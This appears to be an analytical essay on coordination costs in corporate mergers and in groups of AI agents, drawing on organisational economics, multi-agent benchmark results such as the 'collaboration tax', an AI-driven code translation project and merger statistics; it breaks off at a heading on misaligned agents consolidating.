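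Real companies lose less of some messages than others between levels. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy*, based on 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments, reports that control over results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over how people worked showed almost no consistency between levels. A sales target, for example, is easier to pass on than a way of treating customers. Managers may have good reasons to supervise different kinds of work differently, so the inconsistency isn't necessarily a failure.

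### Hard problems and scarce experts

The economist Luis Garicano starts from a different limit, the time of the people who know the most. In the version of his model that Chatterji and colleagues outline, workers face problems of varying difficulty, solve the ones they know how to solve, and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

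If each worker meets 20 problems a day and passes 10% of them to an expert who needs 15 minutes for each, every worker uses half an hour of the expert's time a day, so one expert can support 16 workers in an eight-hour day. Two companies of that size could merge and keep both experts without any loss.

If the merger makes problems less familiar, the same number of workers will need more experts. Workers who now sell the other company's products might pass 15% of their problems to experts instead of 10%. The 32 workers would then need 24 hours of expert time a day, so the company would need a third expert. If nobody else has the right knowledge, workers will have to wait for help or guess.

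AI could make expertise much cheaper, because a company can run more copies of an expert AI but can't copy a person. According to Chatterji and colleagues, Ide and Talamàs added AI agents to this kind of economic model and found that agents able to work alone raise total output more than agents that can only assist. They also found that the most knowledgeable people gain most from agents that work alone, while agents that only assist help workers with less knowledge.

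Copies of an AI agent can't solve a problem that the original can't solve. They also can't help with a problem that never reaches them, and a worker who is confident in a wrong answer won't pass the problem on. After a merger, the two companies' agents may need retraining on when to ask for help, because an answer that was safe in one business may be wrong in the other.

### Delay

Adding people lets a company process more information, but someone then has to combine their results. The economist Roy Radner and others have modelled organisations as networks of processors, each of which takes time to handle one item.

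Suppose a company has 1,024 branches, and adding one branch's sales figure to a running total takes a minute. One person needs 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours, to add up all the figures. If 32 people each handle 32 branches, they finish their parts in 32 minutes. Combining their totals in pairs takes five more rounds of a minute each, so the whole job takes 37 minutes. With 512 people it takes 11 minutes, and more people can't make it faster, because each round can at best halve the number of totals.

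If this company merges with another of the same size, the shortest possible delay rises only from 11 minutes to 12, because a sum is unusually easy to split into parts. But to find out whether any two of 1,024 branch plans conflict, the company might have to compare every pair, making 523,776 comparisons. A merger that doubled the number of plans would roughly quadruple the comparisons.

AI can process information faster than people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that people's conscious reasoning handles as few as 60 bits a second, while current models can take in hundreds of pages or more at once. If each step took a second instead of a minute, the 11-minute delay would become 11 seconds. The steps would still have to happen in order, and signals would still take time to travel, which is why trading firms place their algorithms close to the exchange. If competitors' agents also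 became faster, prices might change so quickly that an 11-second delay would matter as much as an 11-minute delay had before.

### Taxi fleets that added limousines

Rawley (2010), in *Diversification, Coordination Costs, and Organizational Rigidity*, measured what happened when American taxi companies also began running limousines. Local rules had kept the two businesses apart until the 1990s, when many states took over limousine regulation. In 1992, 99% of the taxi companies in his census data had only one line of business. By 1997, 62% also ran limousines.

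The companies that ran both taxis and limousines hoped to share dispatchers, offices and customers between the two services. But managers now had to oversee two kinds of drivers, vehicles and pay schemes, and dispatchers had to choose which kind of car to send. Some taxi drivers disrupted dispatching by picking up passengers meant for limousines.

Cities set taxi fares, so Rawley could use revenue to compare how many paid miles fleets in the same county got from each taxi. He followed 560 fleets from 1992 to 1997. Taxi productivity fell by 36% in fleets that added limousines relative to those that didn't, or by 34% after he adjusted for fleet size and local conditions. The two groups had been almost equally productive in 1992.

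Fleets might still have diversified because their taxi business was about to get worse. To account for this, Rawley used the fact that fleets were less likely to enter limousine markets that a few companies dominated. From those differences between markets, he estimated a fall of 41%.

Rawley then asked how much of the cost came from old routines and contracts that were hard to change. Start-ups were about 21% less productive than established fleets among companies that ran only taxis, but about equally productive among diversified companies, so diversification had eliminated the established fleets' lead. After allowing for other differences, he estimates that this rigidity reduced paid miles per taxi by 16%. That estimate assumes that start-ups and established fleets decided whether to diversify in similar ways.

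These figures measure taxi use, not profit. Some companies deliberately sent valuable customers to their limousines, and a taxi costs less to run when it is idle. But productivity was also much lower when Rawley counted taxis and limousines together, which suggests that the miles didn't simply move from one to the other. This combined measure was less precise because cities didn't set limousine fares.

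Only part of the loss is a general coordination cost. Taxi drivers' pay depended heavily on their own fares, so they had a reason to take the limousines' passengers. Drivers who cared only about the company's profit would have left those passengers to the limousines, but the dispatcher would still have had to manage a more complicated fleet.

### Interdependence and the limits to growth

An unexpected ban on mackerel fishing in Peru gives cleaner evidence about rigidity. Mackerel eat anchovy, so crews that fished for mackerel learned where the anchovy were. The ban forced 41% of the firms studied in *Interdependence and Performance* (Natividad and Rawley, 2016) to stop fishing for mackerel. Over the next 15 months, these firms' anchovy productivity per ship fell by 16% compared with firms that had always fished only for anchovy. The fall was largest where the two activities had depended most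 on each other.

Some of that loss was a lost synergy, because the firms no longer knew where the anchovy were. But for months they also kept sending out their ships as if they still caught both fish. Productivity recovered in the long run. A company that reverses a merger may have the same problem, because it loses the synergies immediately but keeps the routines that went with them. AI agents could change a routine as soon as their instructions changed, but someone would first have to notice that the old routine no longer made sense.

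Companies seem to expect coordination costs when they decide whether to expand. *Synergy, Coordination Costs, and Diversification Choices* (Zhou, 2011) studied American equipment manufacturers from 1993 to 2003. The manufacturers were more likely to enter a new business if it could share more inputs with their existing ones, but less likely to enter any new business if their existing ones already depended on one another in complex ways. The second effect was stronger when the new business would share more inputs.

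The last result is hard to explain by size alone. Sharing inputs creates the synergy, but it also ties the new business to everything the company already does. Zhou argues that coordination costs can grow faster than synergies, so a merger that looks ideal because the companies have much in common may also be the hardest to coordinate. Her study, like Puranam and Singh's study of technology acquisitions, shows only what companies chose.

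Companies can sometimes avoid these costs by reorganising the work. *Can Firms Be Both Broad and Deep* reports that building contractors struggled to put up many types of building while also doing more of each project themselves, but only when coordination overstretched their managers. Centralising key functions reduced the problem. After diversifying, taxi companies relied more on independent professional drivers who could cope with complicated dispatching. Rawley and Simcoe (2010) propose that companies outsource to limit coordination costs.

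Cheap computing helps most when the parts of a business don't depend much on one another. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. One shop's dough had little effect on another's, so each new shop added one link to headquarters and hardly any to the other shops.

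A fast-changing market makes the choice harder, because local managers see changes first but may respond in conflicting ways. *Coordination and Organization Design* (Dessein, Lo and Minami, 2022) found that a large retailer gave local managers more freedom in volatile conditions only where their units had little need to coordinate. Where units had to work closely together, control was more centralized when conditions were more volatile. Faster messages would help headquarters respond, but headquarters would still need enough capacity to work out a joint response before conditions changed again.

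## Coordination costs measured in groups of AI agents

Researchers can copy an AI model, but not an employee, to test whether it does a job better alone or in a group. They give one agent all the information for a task, divide the same information among copies of it, and compare the results. In three recent experiments, the agents in each group worked towards a shared result, so they had no reason to compete. Any loss in a group's performance should therefore come mainly from general coordination costs, not from the withheld help that Yadav and colleagues found.

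### One agent with everything or two with half each

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 32 kinds of puzzle. Some were spatial, such as mazes. Others asked about relationships, such as those in a family tree, or had several constraints to satisfy, as in scheduling a meeting. In the solo version, one agent saw the whole puzzle, gave an answer and had one chance to revise it. In the paired version, two copies of the same model each saw a part that was not enough to solve the puzzle alone, and they exchanged messages until one of them declared an answer. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1.

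The collaboration tax is the difference between the average scores:

tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of two copies with part each

On spatial puzzles, the 11 models averaged 0.748 alone and 0.426 in pairs, a coordination loss of 0.322, or 43% of the solo score.

Two partial maps are harder to read than one complete map, even for a single agent. To control for this, Sun and colleagues also gave one agent both partial views to combine.

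| Type of puzzle | One agent, complete puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| Relationships | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.200 |
| Constraints | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.129 |

A single agent lost little performance when it had to combine the views by itself. Between 80% and 86% of the performance loss arose only when two agents had to combine them together. Every model's performance fell most on the spatial puzzles, where one wrong step can spoil the rest of a route.

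Sun and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles that allow several equally good descriptions, such as counting a maze's rows from the top or from the bottom. The tax therefore partly reflects incompatible conventions, which can arise even between copies of one model. The scoring may also have exaggerated the tax slightly, because GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, extracted the final answer from each transcript and may have made more mistakes with long conversations than with one agent's reply.

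### Where the conversations failed

A pair of agents can go wrong at four stages. They may rely on facts neither has seen (grounding), fail to ask for missing facts (querying), fail to combine their views (integration), or accept an answer without working through it again (re-derivation).

In one street-map puzzle, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls it could see. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, so the pair planned a route around walls in the wrong places. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle without asking each other for any, and got one of 12 details right. A pair of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents ended a maze conversation after four messages, having agreed on only one step. In another maze, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent marked a square as a wall on its combined map, called the same square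 open a few lines later, and ended the conversation before its partner could object.

About two-thirds of failed conversations went wrong at more than one stage, while 13% failed without any of these four faults.

Better instructions recovered about 38% of the tax (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). Sun and colleagues told the agents to give a source for every figure, ask a specific question early, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and redo each other's reasoning before finishing. The agents took fewer turns but wrote 43% more text, so higher token costs would offset some of the benefit to a company.

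The size of the improvement is less certain than that interval suggests. By one calculation the pairs' average score rose by 0.079, but a comparison covering 31 of the 32 puzzles shows a rise about half as large, from 0.402 to 0.439. That starting score is well below the average of about 0.62 for all 11 models' pairs, so the prompt test may have relied on weaker models, which have more of these mistakes to correct.

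### Stronger models and unequal pairs

The weakest models lost roughly half their solo score when they worked in pairs, while the strongest lost far less. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself, a drop of 0.062. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.945 alone and 0.869 in a pair, a drop of 0.076. The solo agent had a chance to revise its answer, however, and without that revision Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.899 alone, which would reduce its drop to 0.030.

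Sun and colleagues say the tax falls without exception as models become more capable. But their chart orders the models by how much performance each one lost, which guarantees an unbroken fall. The difference between the strongest and weakest models is still large. On constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone, perhaps because a partner caught some mistakes.

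The experiment also paired GPT-4.1-nano, a weak model, with three strong ones. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.352, and two copies of a strong model scored between 0.802 and 0.932. The mixed pairs scored between 0.706 and 0.756, closer to the strong pairs than to the weak pair. A strong agent can probably do most of the reasoning itself if its partner passes on the facts accurately.

For a mixed pair, the tax is the stronger model's solo score minus the pair's score. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano averaged 0.731 together, a tax of 0.994 − 0.731 = 0.263, which is about four times the tax for two copies of GPT-5. On these puzzles, a company with one of each would do better to replace the weak model with a second copy of the strong one, though that might not be true if the weak model had special knowledge. No pair combined two strong models from different developers, so the results can't show whether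 different models of equal ability coordinate worse than copies.

### Groups of up to 100 agents

Two agents can keep track of each other fairly easily. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 2 to 100 agents, using three models with public weights, on 30 calculation tasks at three levels of difficulty. It divided the data equally among the agents. For the easiest tasks, one agent could collect everyone's partial results, for example to find the largest number. The middle level mostly required exchanges between neighbours, as with a running total. The hardest tasks, such as sorting a list, could require information from every agent.

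Each agent had the same amount of data whatever the group's size, so a group of 100 had 50 times as much in total as a pair. The agents decided for themselves what to send and to whom. For comparison, one agent received all the data. Liu and colleagues measured the loss as

share lost = 1 − group's success rate / single agent's success rate

The table gives the single agent's success rate and then the group's, for GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI.

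| Number of agents in the group | Easiest tasks | Middle level | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% → 82.0% | 90.0% → 62.0% | 80.0% → 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% → 51.3% | 73.3% → 22.0% | 60.0% → 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% → 18.0% | 30.0% → 6.0% | 26.7% → 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% → 10.0% | 13.3% → 5.0% | 10.0% → 0% |

With two agents, the loss ranged from 15% on the easiest tasks to 49% on the hardest. With 50 agents, it was 80% on tasks of middle difficulty and 100% on the hardest. These percentages overstate the effect of group size, because the single agent also got much worse as the data grew. On the hardest tasks, the gap between the single agent and the group was 39 percentage points with two agents and about 27 with 50.

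The groups did worse than the single agent at every size and every level. They should have had an advantage, because the single agent's performance declined as it had to handle more and more data, while each agent in a group had a constant share. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded about twice as often as GPT-OSS-120B overall, but it too failed all of the hardest tasks with 50 or more agents.

The test was harder than most real work because every agent had to submit the complete answer. To sort a list, each agent had to handle all of it, even though the data was divided among them. A company usually needs only one correct copy, or can let each agent keep its own part of the list.

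Some failures were unrelated to that rule. In 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, agents submitted answers before they had heard from enough others. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents and gave 208 when the correct answer was 114. Agents disagreed in 30% of runs, and in 29% they had all the data but miscalculated. A run could have more than one of these faults. In larger groups, agents also sent fewer messages to each of the others. For DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, the average fell from 2.8 in groups of two to 0.14 in groups of 100.

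The agents often found a sensible way to organise themselves. When they had to find the largest number, for instance, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent. But on the hardest tasks, groups in which a leader emerged did worse, because the leader received more data than it could handle.

### Financial analysis and Minecraft recipes

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google, compared single agents with four kinds of group on tasks that were closer to real jobs. In one kind, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without checking them. In the others, the agents debated with one another, worked under a controller, or did some of both. The experiment covered nine models, six benchmarks and 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Groups and single agents had the same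 tools and total budget for reasoning.

| Work | One agent's success rate | Best group, relative to one agent | Worst group, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

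On average, the groups did 0.3% worse than one agent. Small differences in the table mean little, particularly for command-line and software tasks, where each combination had only 20 tasks. Picking the best of four uncertain results also makes the groups look better than they are.

The largest gain was in financial analysis, where one agent studied news and regulation, another studied company filings, and a third studied the effect on operations. A controller combined their findings, and the success rate rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1%. In Minecraft, a single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. When a controller split the same job among three agents, one of them checked an inventory that they could all already see. Independent agents did worst in Minecraft, with a success rate of 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent.

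The fixed budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, so adding agents left each with less capacity to reason. A company could give a larger group more tokens, which might reduce the loss in Minecraft and increase the gain in financial analysis, but it would also have to pay for more exchanges. In the experiment, a single agent took an average of 7.2 turns, while a group with a controller took 27.7. The formula Kim and colleagues fitted to such figures implies that going from three agents to six would nearly triple the number of turns.

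In their best-known result, Kim and colleagues report that errors were amplified 17.2 times among independent agents and 4.4 times under a controller. They estimated these factors from the extra work that mistakes caused, not from how often groups failed. Across the six benchmarks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, independent groups 63.0% and groups with a controller 53.7%. Independent groups therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and groups with a controller failed about as often as single agents. Central checking reduced failures compared with independent groups, but by much less than the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 suggest.

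Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict success. It explained 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. A simpler version that used only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full model did better at ranking the arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of cases that weren't used to fit it. Those cases came from benchmarks that were already in its data, and it predicted success rates poorly on a completely new benchmark.

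The most reliable pattern was that groups helped less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Office tasks were an exception, since agents that debated each other did better there than a single agent, which succeeded 62.9% of the time. If the pattern holds, better models will make groups less useful for today's tasks, though companies may give their agents harder ones.

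### Sixty-four agents and half a million lines of code

Large parallel projects have worked despite these losses. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. For much of the work, he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is newer than any model in the three experiments.

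The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner set up four groups of 16 agents and gave each group its own working copy of the code. They translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and each change went through two reviews for faults. At first none of the code would compile into a working program, so agents spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors, one section of the program at a time.

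Sumner says that Anthropic has used the Rust version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, that startup is 10% faster on Linux, and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a software developer, found an unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. His check confirms that Anthropic shipped the new code, but doesn't show how many faults it contains.

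Translating a program is unusually easy to divide because the old program already specified what each part should do. An agent could work on one file without negotiating its purpose with 63 others, and the compiler could often detect when two translated parts didn't fit together. Agents solving a maze have no reference like the old program, so if one misreads a wall, its partner may not find out until the route fails.

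Nobody had a single agent do the same translation, so we can't tell how much effort the project wasted on coordination. But a company might accept a lot of wasted effort to finish sooner. Sixty-four agents working for two days do 128 days of work for one agent. Even if half of that had been wasted, a single agent would have needed about 64 days. The three experiments measured mainly the quality of answers, so their results mostly leave out the benefit of finishing sooner.

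### What better agents could avoid

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents' failures and found that coordination costs often cancel the benefit of working together. Only two of those papers focused on groups of agents, so the finding has a narrow basis. The review also notes that computer scientists studied coordination problems long before language models existed. Language models have added new causes, such as vague descriptions of each agent's role.

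Most of the performance lost to coordination in Sun and colleagues' puzzles reflects the limits of present models. Each agent could have sent its whole view in a message, and its partner could then have solved the puzzle alone. Two perfect agents would have lost nothing, because a single agent with both partial views did almost as well as one with the complete puzzle. Asking more questions and checking answers would remove much of the loss, and newer models may already do this better. Agents could also improve by not submitting too early and by making fewer calculation errors when they have all the data.

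But sending everything takes more processing, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Suppose a task involves 100,000 tokens of documents, and two agents read half each. If the answer could depend on any detail, one agent must pass on its entire half. That agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 50,000, and the other reads 100,000, so they process 200,000 in total and one of them still ends up holding everything. If a 5,000-token summary is enough, they process only 110,000 tokens and can read their halves at the same time.

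The overhead of dividing work among agents therefore depends on how much each agent needs to know about the others' work. Better agents may write better summaries, but even they can't safely leave out a detail without knowing whether a partner will need it. Sequential work has a similar limit, because extra agents, however capable, have to wait when each step depends on the result of the last.

### Shared control without shared information

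All three experiments compared one agent that had all the information with several agents that shared it. None compared two separate groups of agents with the same groups after consolidation, which is the comparison a company would most want. In all three, the single agent could also receive all the data, even if it then handled them badly. The experiments therefore support giving a task to one agent when its context can comfortably hold everything, but they are weaker evidence about tasks too large for that.

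Putting several agents under common control doesn't by itself eliminate coordination costs, and neither does replacing them with copies of one model. Two copies of GPT-5 have identical weights but still incur these costs when each sees only part of a puzzle. Combining models could help more if it produced one agent with the skills to do a job that previously needed several specialists. The company would still have to give that agent all the information for the job.

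The company with three vendors' agents in sales, support and billing could replace them with three copies of one model. If it keeps the departments separate, a customer's complaint about a promised discount still has to pass between copies. It could instead let each copy handle everything for a third of the customers. Each customer's records would probably fit in one context, and the copies would rarely need to communicate. Dividing the work by customer is less effective for decisions that affect all customers at once, such as how to share out scarce stock.

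If the company keeps different models under a controller, it may not need its best model in charge. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, a weak controller with strong workers did better than a strong controller with weak workers. Sakana AI's small Conductor model fits that pattern. But a controller that must combine large amounts of detail can become overloaded, as the leaders did in Liu and colleagues' hardest tasks.

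A company can measure its own coordination overhead before it reorganises by giving the same sample of past jobs to one agent with all the records and to the proposed group, then comparing the results and the cost. If some jobs are too large for one agent, the company could test smaller jobs of the same kind, but those tests would probably underestimate the coordination problems a large group would have.

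## From merger failure rates to AI consolidation

This example uses invented figures to show how the costs of a merger can add up. Suppose two companies could produce $40 million in synergies by merging, but would lose $6 million to clashing cultures, $8 million to departing staff, $7 million to joining their systems, $5 million to internal conflict and $8 million to the difficulty of coordinating a larger organisation. These costs total $34 million, leaving a combined gain of $6 million. If the acquirer pays a premium of $25 million, it loses $19 million.

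If AI agents did the same work in both businesses and one owner consolidated them without paying a premium, the owner could replace all the agents with copies of one model that share a goal, or keep the different models and put them under common control.

| $ million | Two companies | Replacement by copies | Common control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergies | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Culture | −6 | −1 | −4 |
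| Departures | −8 | −1 | −1 |
| Systems | −7 | −4 | −7 |
| Internal conflict | −5 | 0 | −3 |
| Scale | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Combined gain | 6 | 26 | 17 |

The AI entries are guesses based on what causes each cost. Copies of the same model avoid most human frictions and need fewer links between systems than different models do, but they can still develop different conventions or lose some of what the old agents knew. The entry for scale is 8 in every column because even agents with the same goal have to find out what the others know.

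### The cost that decides the result

If the scale cost triples to 24, the copies' gain falls from 26 to 10. Raising any other single cost back to its level in the human merger would matter less, leaving a gain of between 19 and 23. With the scale cost tripled, common control would gain only 1, and the merger of the two companies would lose 10.

The table also assumes that the synergies stay at 40, which favors the copies. If one of the old models was unusually good at its job, replacing it could destroy some of the value the owner hoped to gain. Copies come out 9 ahead of common control, so they become the worse choice if replacement loses more than 9 of the 40 in synergies.

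For a larger consolidation, the result depends on how fast the scale cost grows. Suppose a consolidation n times as large has n times the synergies and n times the other costs, but n² times the scale cost, as it might if every agent had to keep in touch with every other. Then

combined gain = (40 − f)n − 8n²

where f is the total of all the costs except scale. The gain is highest when n = (40 − f)/16 and reaches zero when n is twice that.

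| | Other costs (f) | Best size (n) | Size at which the gain is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 26 | 0.9 | 1.75 |
| Common control | 15 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Replacement by copies | 6 | 2.1 | 4.25 |

Eliminating most of the human frictions and all of the conflict makes the best size about 2.4 times as large, but still finite. If each agent needs only a fixed number of contacts, the scale cost grows in proportion to n, so the copies' gain is 26n and the limit disappears. The most important assumption is therefore how much the agents need to know about one another's work as the group grows, and corporate failure rates contain almost no information about that.

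### A failure rate depends on whose loss it counts

In a large hypothetical set of mergers like the invented one, combined gains average 6 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds fall between −14 and 26. If every acquirer pays a premium of 25, 83% of acquirers lose money, but only 38% of the mergers reduce the combined value of the two companies.

With the same spread, replacement by copies would fail 10% of the time, or 31% if the scale cost tripled. Applying the 83% failure rate to AI agents would mostly count the effect of a premium that owners don't pay when they consolidate their own agents.

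An acquirer can also profit from a merger that makes neither business more productive, so it would be a mistake to treat profit as proof of higher productivity. Meeks and Meeks trace such profits line by line through a merged company's accounts. For example, a company that borrows to buy the target can deduct the interest from its taxable profit. Buying a competitor can also let the merged company raise its prices.

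US airlines lost about $60 billion between 2000 and the 2008 crash. Four mergers between 2008 and 2013 left four airlines with more than 80% of domestic capacity. They cut flights, raised prices and made $75 billion from 2009 to 2017. The recovery from the recession must have helped, but Meeks and Meeks attribute the turnaround largely to market power. The airlines' accounts don't include the harm to passengers who could no longer afford to fly.

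Such gains may be common. *Are US Industries Becoming More Concentrated* reports that mergers within an industry have become more profitable for shareholders, especially in industries that have become more concentrated. Amorim Cabaço (2025) studied American merger waves since 1980 and found that merger announcements raised the share prices of acquirers and their competitors. Yet the waves were followed by lasting declines in national output and labour productivity, and by rising prices. Merger waves often come late in a boom, so some of that decline might have happened anyway.

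A company that consolidates its own agents pays no acquisition premium, but it also gets no tax deduction for buying a target and doesn't eliminate a competitor. Some of the reasons corporate mergers succeed therefore don't apply to it.

### The mergers that companies choose

Failure rates describe only the mergers that companies completed. Companies would have dropped many others after looking at the accounts or failing to agree on a price. Suppose that 60 of every 100 possible mergers would destroy value. If companies go ahead with a third of those 60 and three-quarters of the 40 good ones, they complete 20 bad mergers and 30 good ones. The observed failure rate is 40%, but if companies were ordered to carry out all 100, it would be 60%.

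Other kinds of selection push the observed failure rate up. Some executives pursue deals that benefit mainly themselves, and competition authorities may block mergers that would have been very profitable by reducing competition. Without knowing how strong each effect is, we can't tell whether completed mergers are better or worse than the ones that never happened.

The best-known mergers are also an unrepresentative sample. In his Chicago Booth article, Kaplan observes that big deals that go wrong make better news stories than successful ones. He adds that the most successful acquisitions are often midsize ones that increase the acquirer's size by 10–20%, and few of those become famous. The Daimler-Chrysler merger is therefore a poor guide even to ordinary corporate mergers.

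AI consolidations will be selected differently from corporate mergers. A company can test a new arrangement of agents on past work and abandon it within a day, and outsiders may never hear about it. If trials are cheap and easy to reverse, companies will also try more doubtful ideas. A larger share of consolidations than of mergers could then fail, with a much smaller total loss.

### Companies keep merging anyway

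Companies have continued to merge on a huge scale despite poor results, so a high failure rate doesn't by itself suggest that AI agents won't consolidate much. Meeks and Meeks cite a study of 4,450 American acquisitions, each worth more than $100 million, completed between 2002 and 2017. Over two years, the acquirers' shareholders did 5.3% worse on average than those of similar companies that made no acquisition. The average acquirer came out ahead in only three of the fifteen years.

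Companies worldwide spent at least $4 trillion on acquisitions each year from 2014 to 2018, and more than $5 trillion in 2021. At the peaks of the merger cycle, American and European companies have spent two or three times as much on acquisitions as on buildings, machines and other fixed assets.

LSEG's *The State of Global M&A 2026* (2026) puts the value of global M&A in 2025 at $4.6 trillion, 49% more than in 2024 and the second-highest figure in more than forty years of records. According to Jones (2026), also at LSEG, deals from January to July 2026 were worth $3.19 trillion, 36% more than in the same months of 2025, although the number of deals fell by 10%. Forty-eight deals worth more than $10 billion each made up about 40% of that value.

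Some of this money didn't go into mergers in the usual sense. Toole says much of the growth is "more capital investment", as companies and investment funds put money into other businesses (Kuhr and Toole, 2026). Activity also rises and falls quickly. According to the Tribune's *Global M&A value falls 36.9% to USD 781 billion in Q3* (2026), deal value fell by more than a third from the second quarter to the third, based on figures from S&P Global, which counts deals differently. But these swings are small compared with the growth since the 1980s.

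By 2018, other companies had taken over 83% of the larger companies listed on British stock exchanges in 1948. Fear of being taken over is itself a reason to merge. Meeks and Meeks describe how the heads of two British banks, National Provincial and Westminster, agreed to create a bank too big for anyone else to take over. Such a merger can make sense to both sides even if it adds nothing to their joint profit.

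Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) found in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* that large companies' share of the American economy has also grown persistently over the past century, at first mainly in manufacturing and mining, and since the 1970s mainly in services and trade. Chicago Booth reports their estimate that the largest 0.1% of companies held 47% of corporate assets in the 1930s and hold 88% now. *M&A and the Rise of Concentration*, which uses census data, attributes 44% of the increase in overall concentration to mergers.

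Using census data up to 2022, the advocacy group ITIF argues in *Still Insignificant* (2025) that concentration hasn't risen much, and that it looks lower when the figures include imports and exports. Shapiro and Yurukoglu argue in *Trends in Competition in the United States* (2024) that the evidence doesn't show a widespread decline in competition. They think many of the changes probably result from competition itself, since a company that grows by serving customers better also raises concentration. Their argument is about whether consolidation harms customers, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that companies keep merging.

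Owners of AI agents may behave similarly. If a competitor has put all its agents under one controller and cut its prices, a company may feel it has to do the same before it knows whether the change will be profitable. It may also consolidate because it finds one vendor simpler to manage, or to keep a rival from getting a useful model.

### Consolidation without a deal

If mergers account for 44% of the rise in concentration, more than half has other causes. Retailing shows how one company can replace others without buying them. According to figures cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, retailers with a single location had about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 but only about a third in 2007. In another study they cite, the spread of chains into new areas explains most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990. Chains sometimes buy other chains, but they can also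 open a store near a local shop and take its customers, and if the shop closes as a result, merger statistics don't include it.

AI could make this kind of growth much easier. Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, asks why a company that can copy a worker for any task would pay another firm's markup. He quotes Branwen's explanation that excellent companies don't spread copies of themselves across the economy because they consist of people, who can't be copied, which makes even their own culture hard to preserve. A company made of AI agents could enter a new industry by running more copies of them. Patel expects data and other intellectual property to remain hard to obtain. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or copy workers with the same skills, but it would still lack the millions of hours of driving data that trained Tesla's software, so some companies would still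 buy others for their data.

When one model displaces others, its owner avoids most of the costs in the invented merger because it takes on none of the losing companies' staff, systems or internal disputes. It also gets none of their knowledge. Customers do much of the integration themselves by rewriting their instructions and tools for the new model.

An owner or a government can also order a consolidation. Dai thought some countries might nationalise their productive resources and put them all under one AGI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader, to outcompete countries that didn't. An order involves no premium, but it removes some of the checks that make companies abandon bad mergers, since the target can't refuse and the price can't become too high. The work of joining systems and coordinating a larger group remains.

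### One dominant system or many

Dai makes the strongest case for one system. He argues that merging saves what internal conflicts would waste and also improves pricing. When monopolies in different industries merge, they can charge each other only what one more unit costs to make, so high prices prevent fewer useful trades. In the invented merger, though, the scale cost remains even after every conflict and human friction is removed, so Dai's conclusion holds only if that cost grows no faster than the synergies.

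Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that the centre of a network tends to gain power because a headquarters can punish a member by cutting it off from the whole network, while a member can withhold only what it owns. They also cite studies in which a single capable agent with good tools did better than groups of agents.

However, they explain why many systems might survive even if AI made every decision. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, and AI agents may create new situations faster than anyone can plan for them. Separate agents may therefore need authority to act on their own when something unexpected happens. Governments can also keep systems separate by blocking mergers or by requiring companies to let customers move their data to a competitor.

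Patel's point that a firm needs an outside market to correct its plans is also a reason to have many systems. Suppose each independent planner has a 5% chance each year of making a ruinous mistake. One system running the whole economy would ruin everything about once every 20 years. Ten separate systems would lose the same share of output on average, but they would almost never all fail at once. A single system could therefore produce more in a typical year and still be a bad choice for anyone who couldn't survive a year in which it failed.

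Having many companies offers protection only if they make mistakes independently. Ten firms that run copies of the same model might make the same mistake in the same week. Someone who wants many competing systems should therefore count the distinct models and sources of instructions as well as the firms.

### If misaligned agents consolidate

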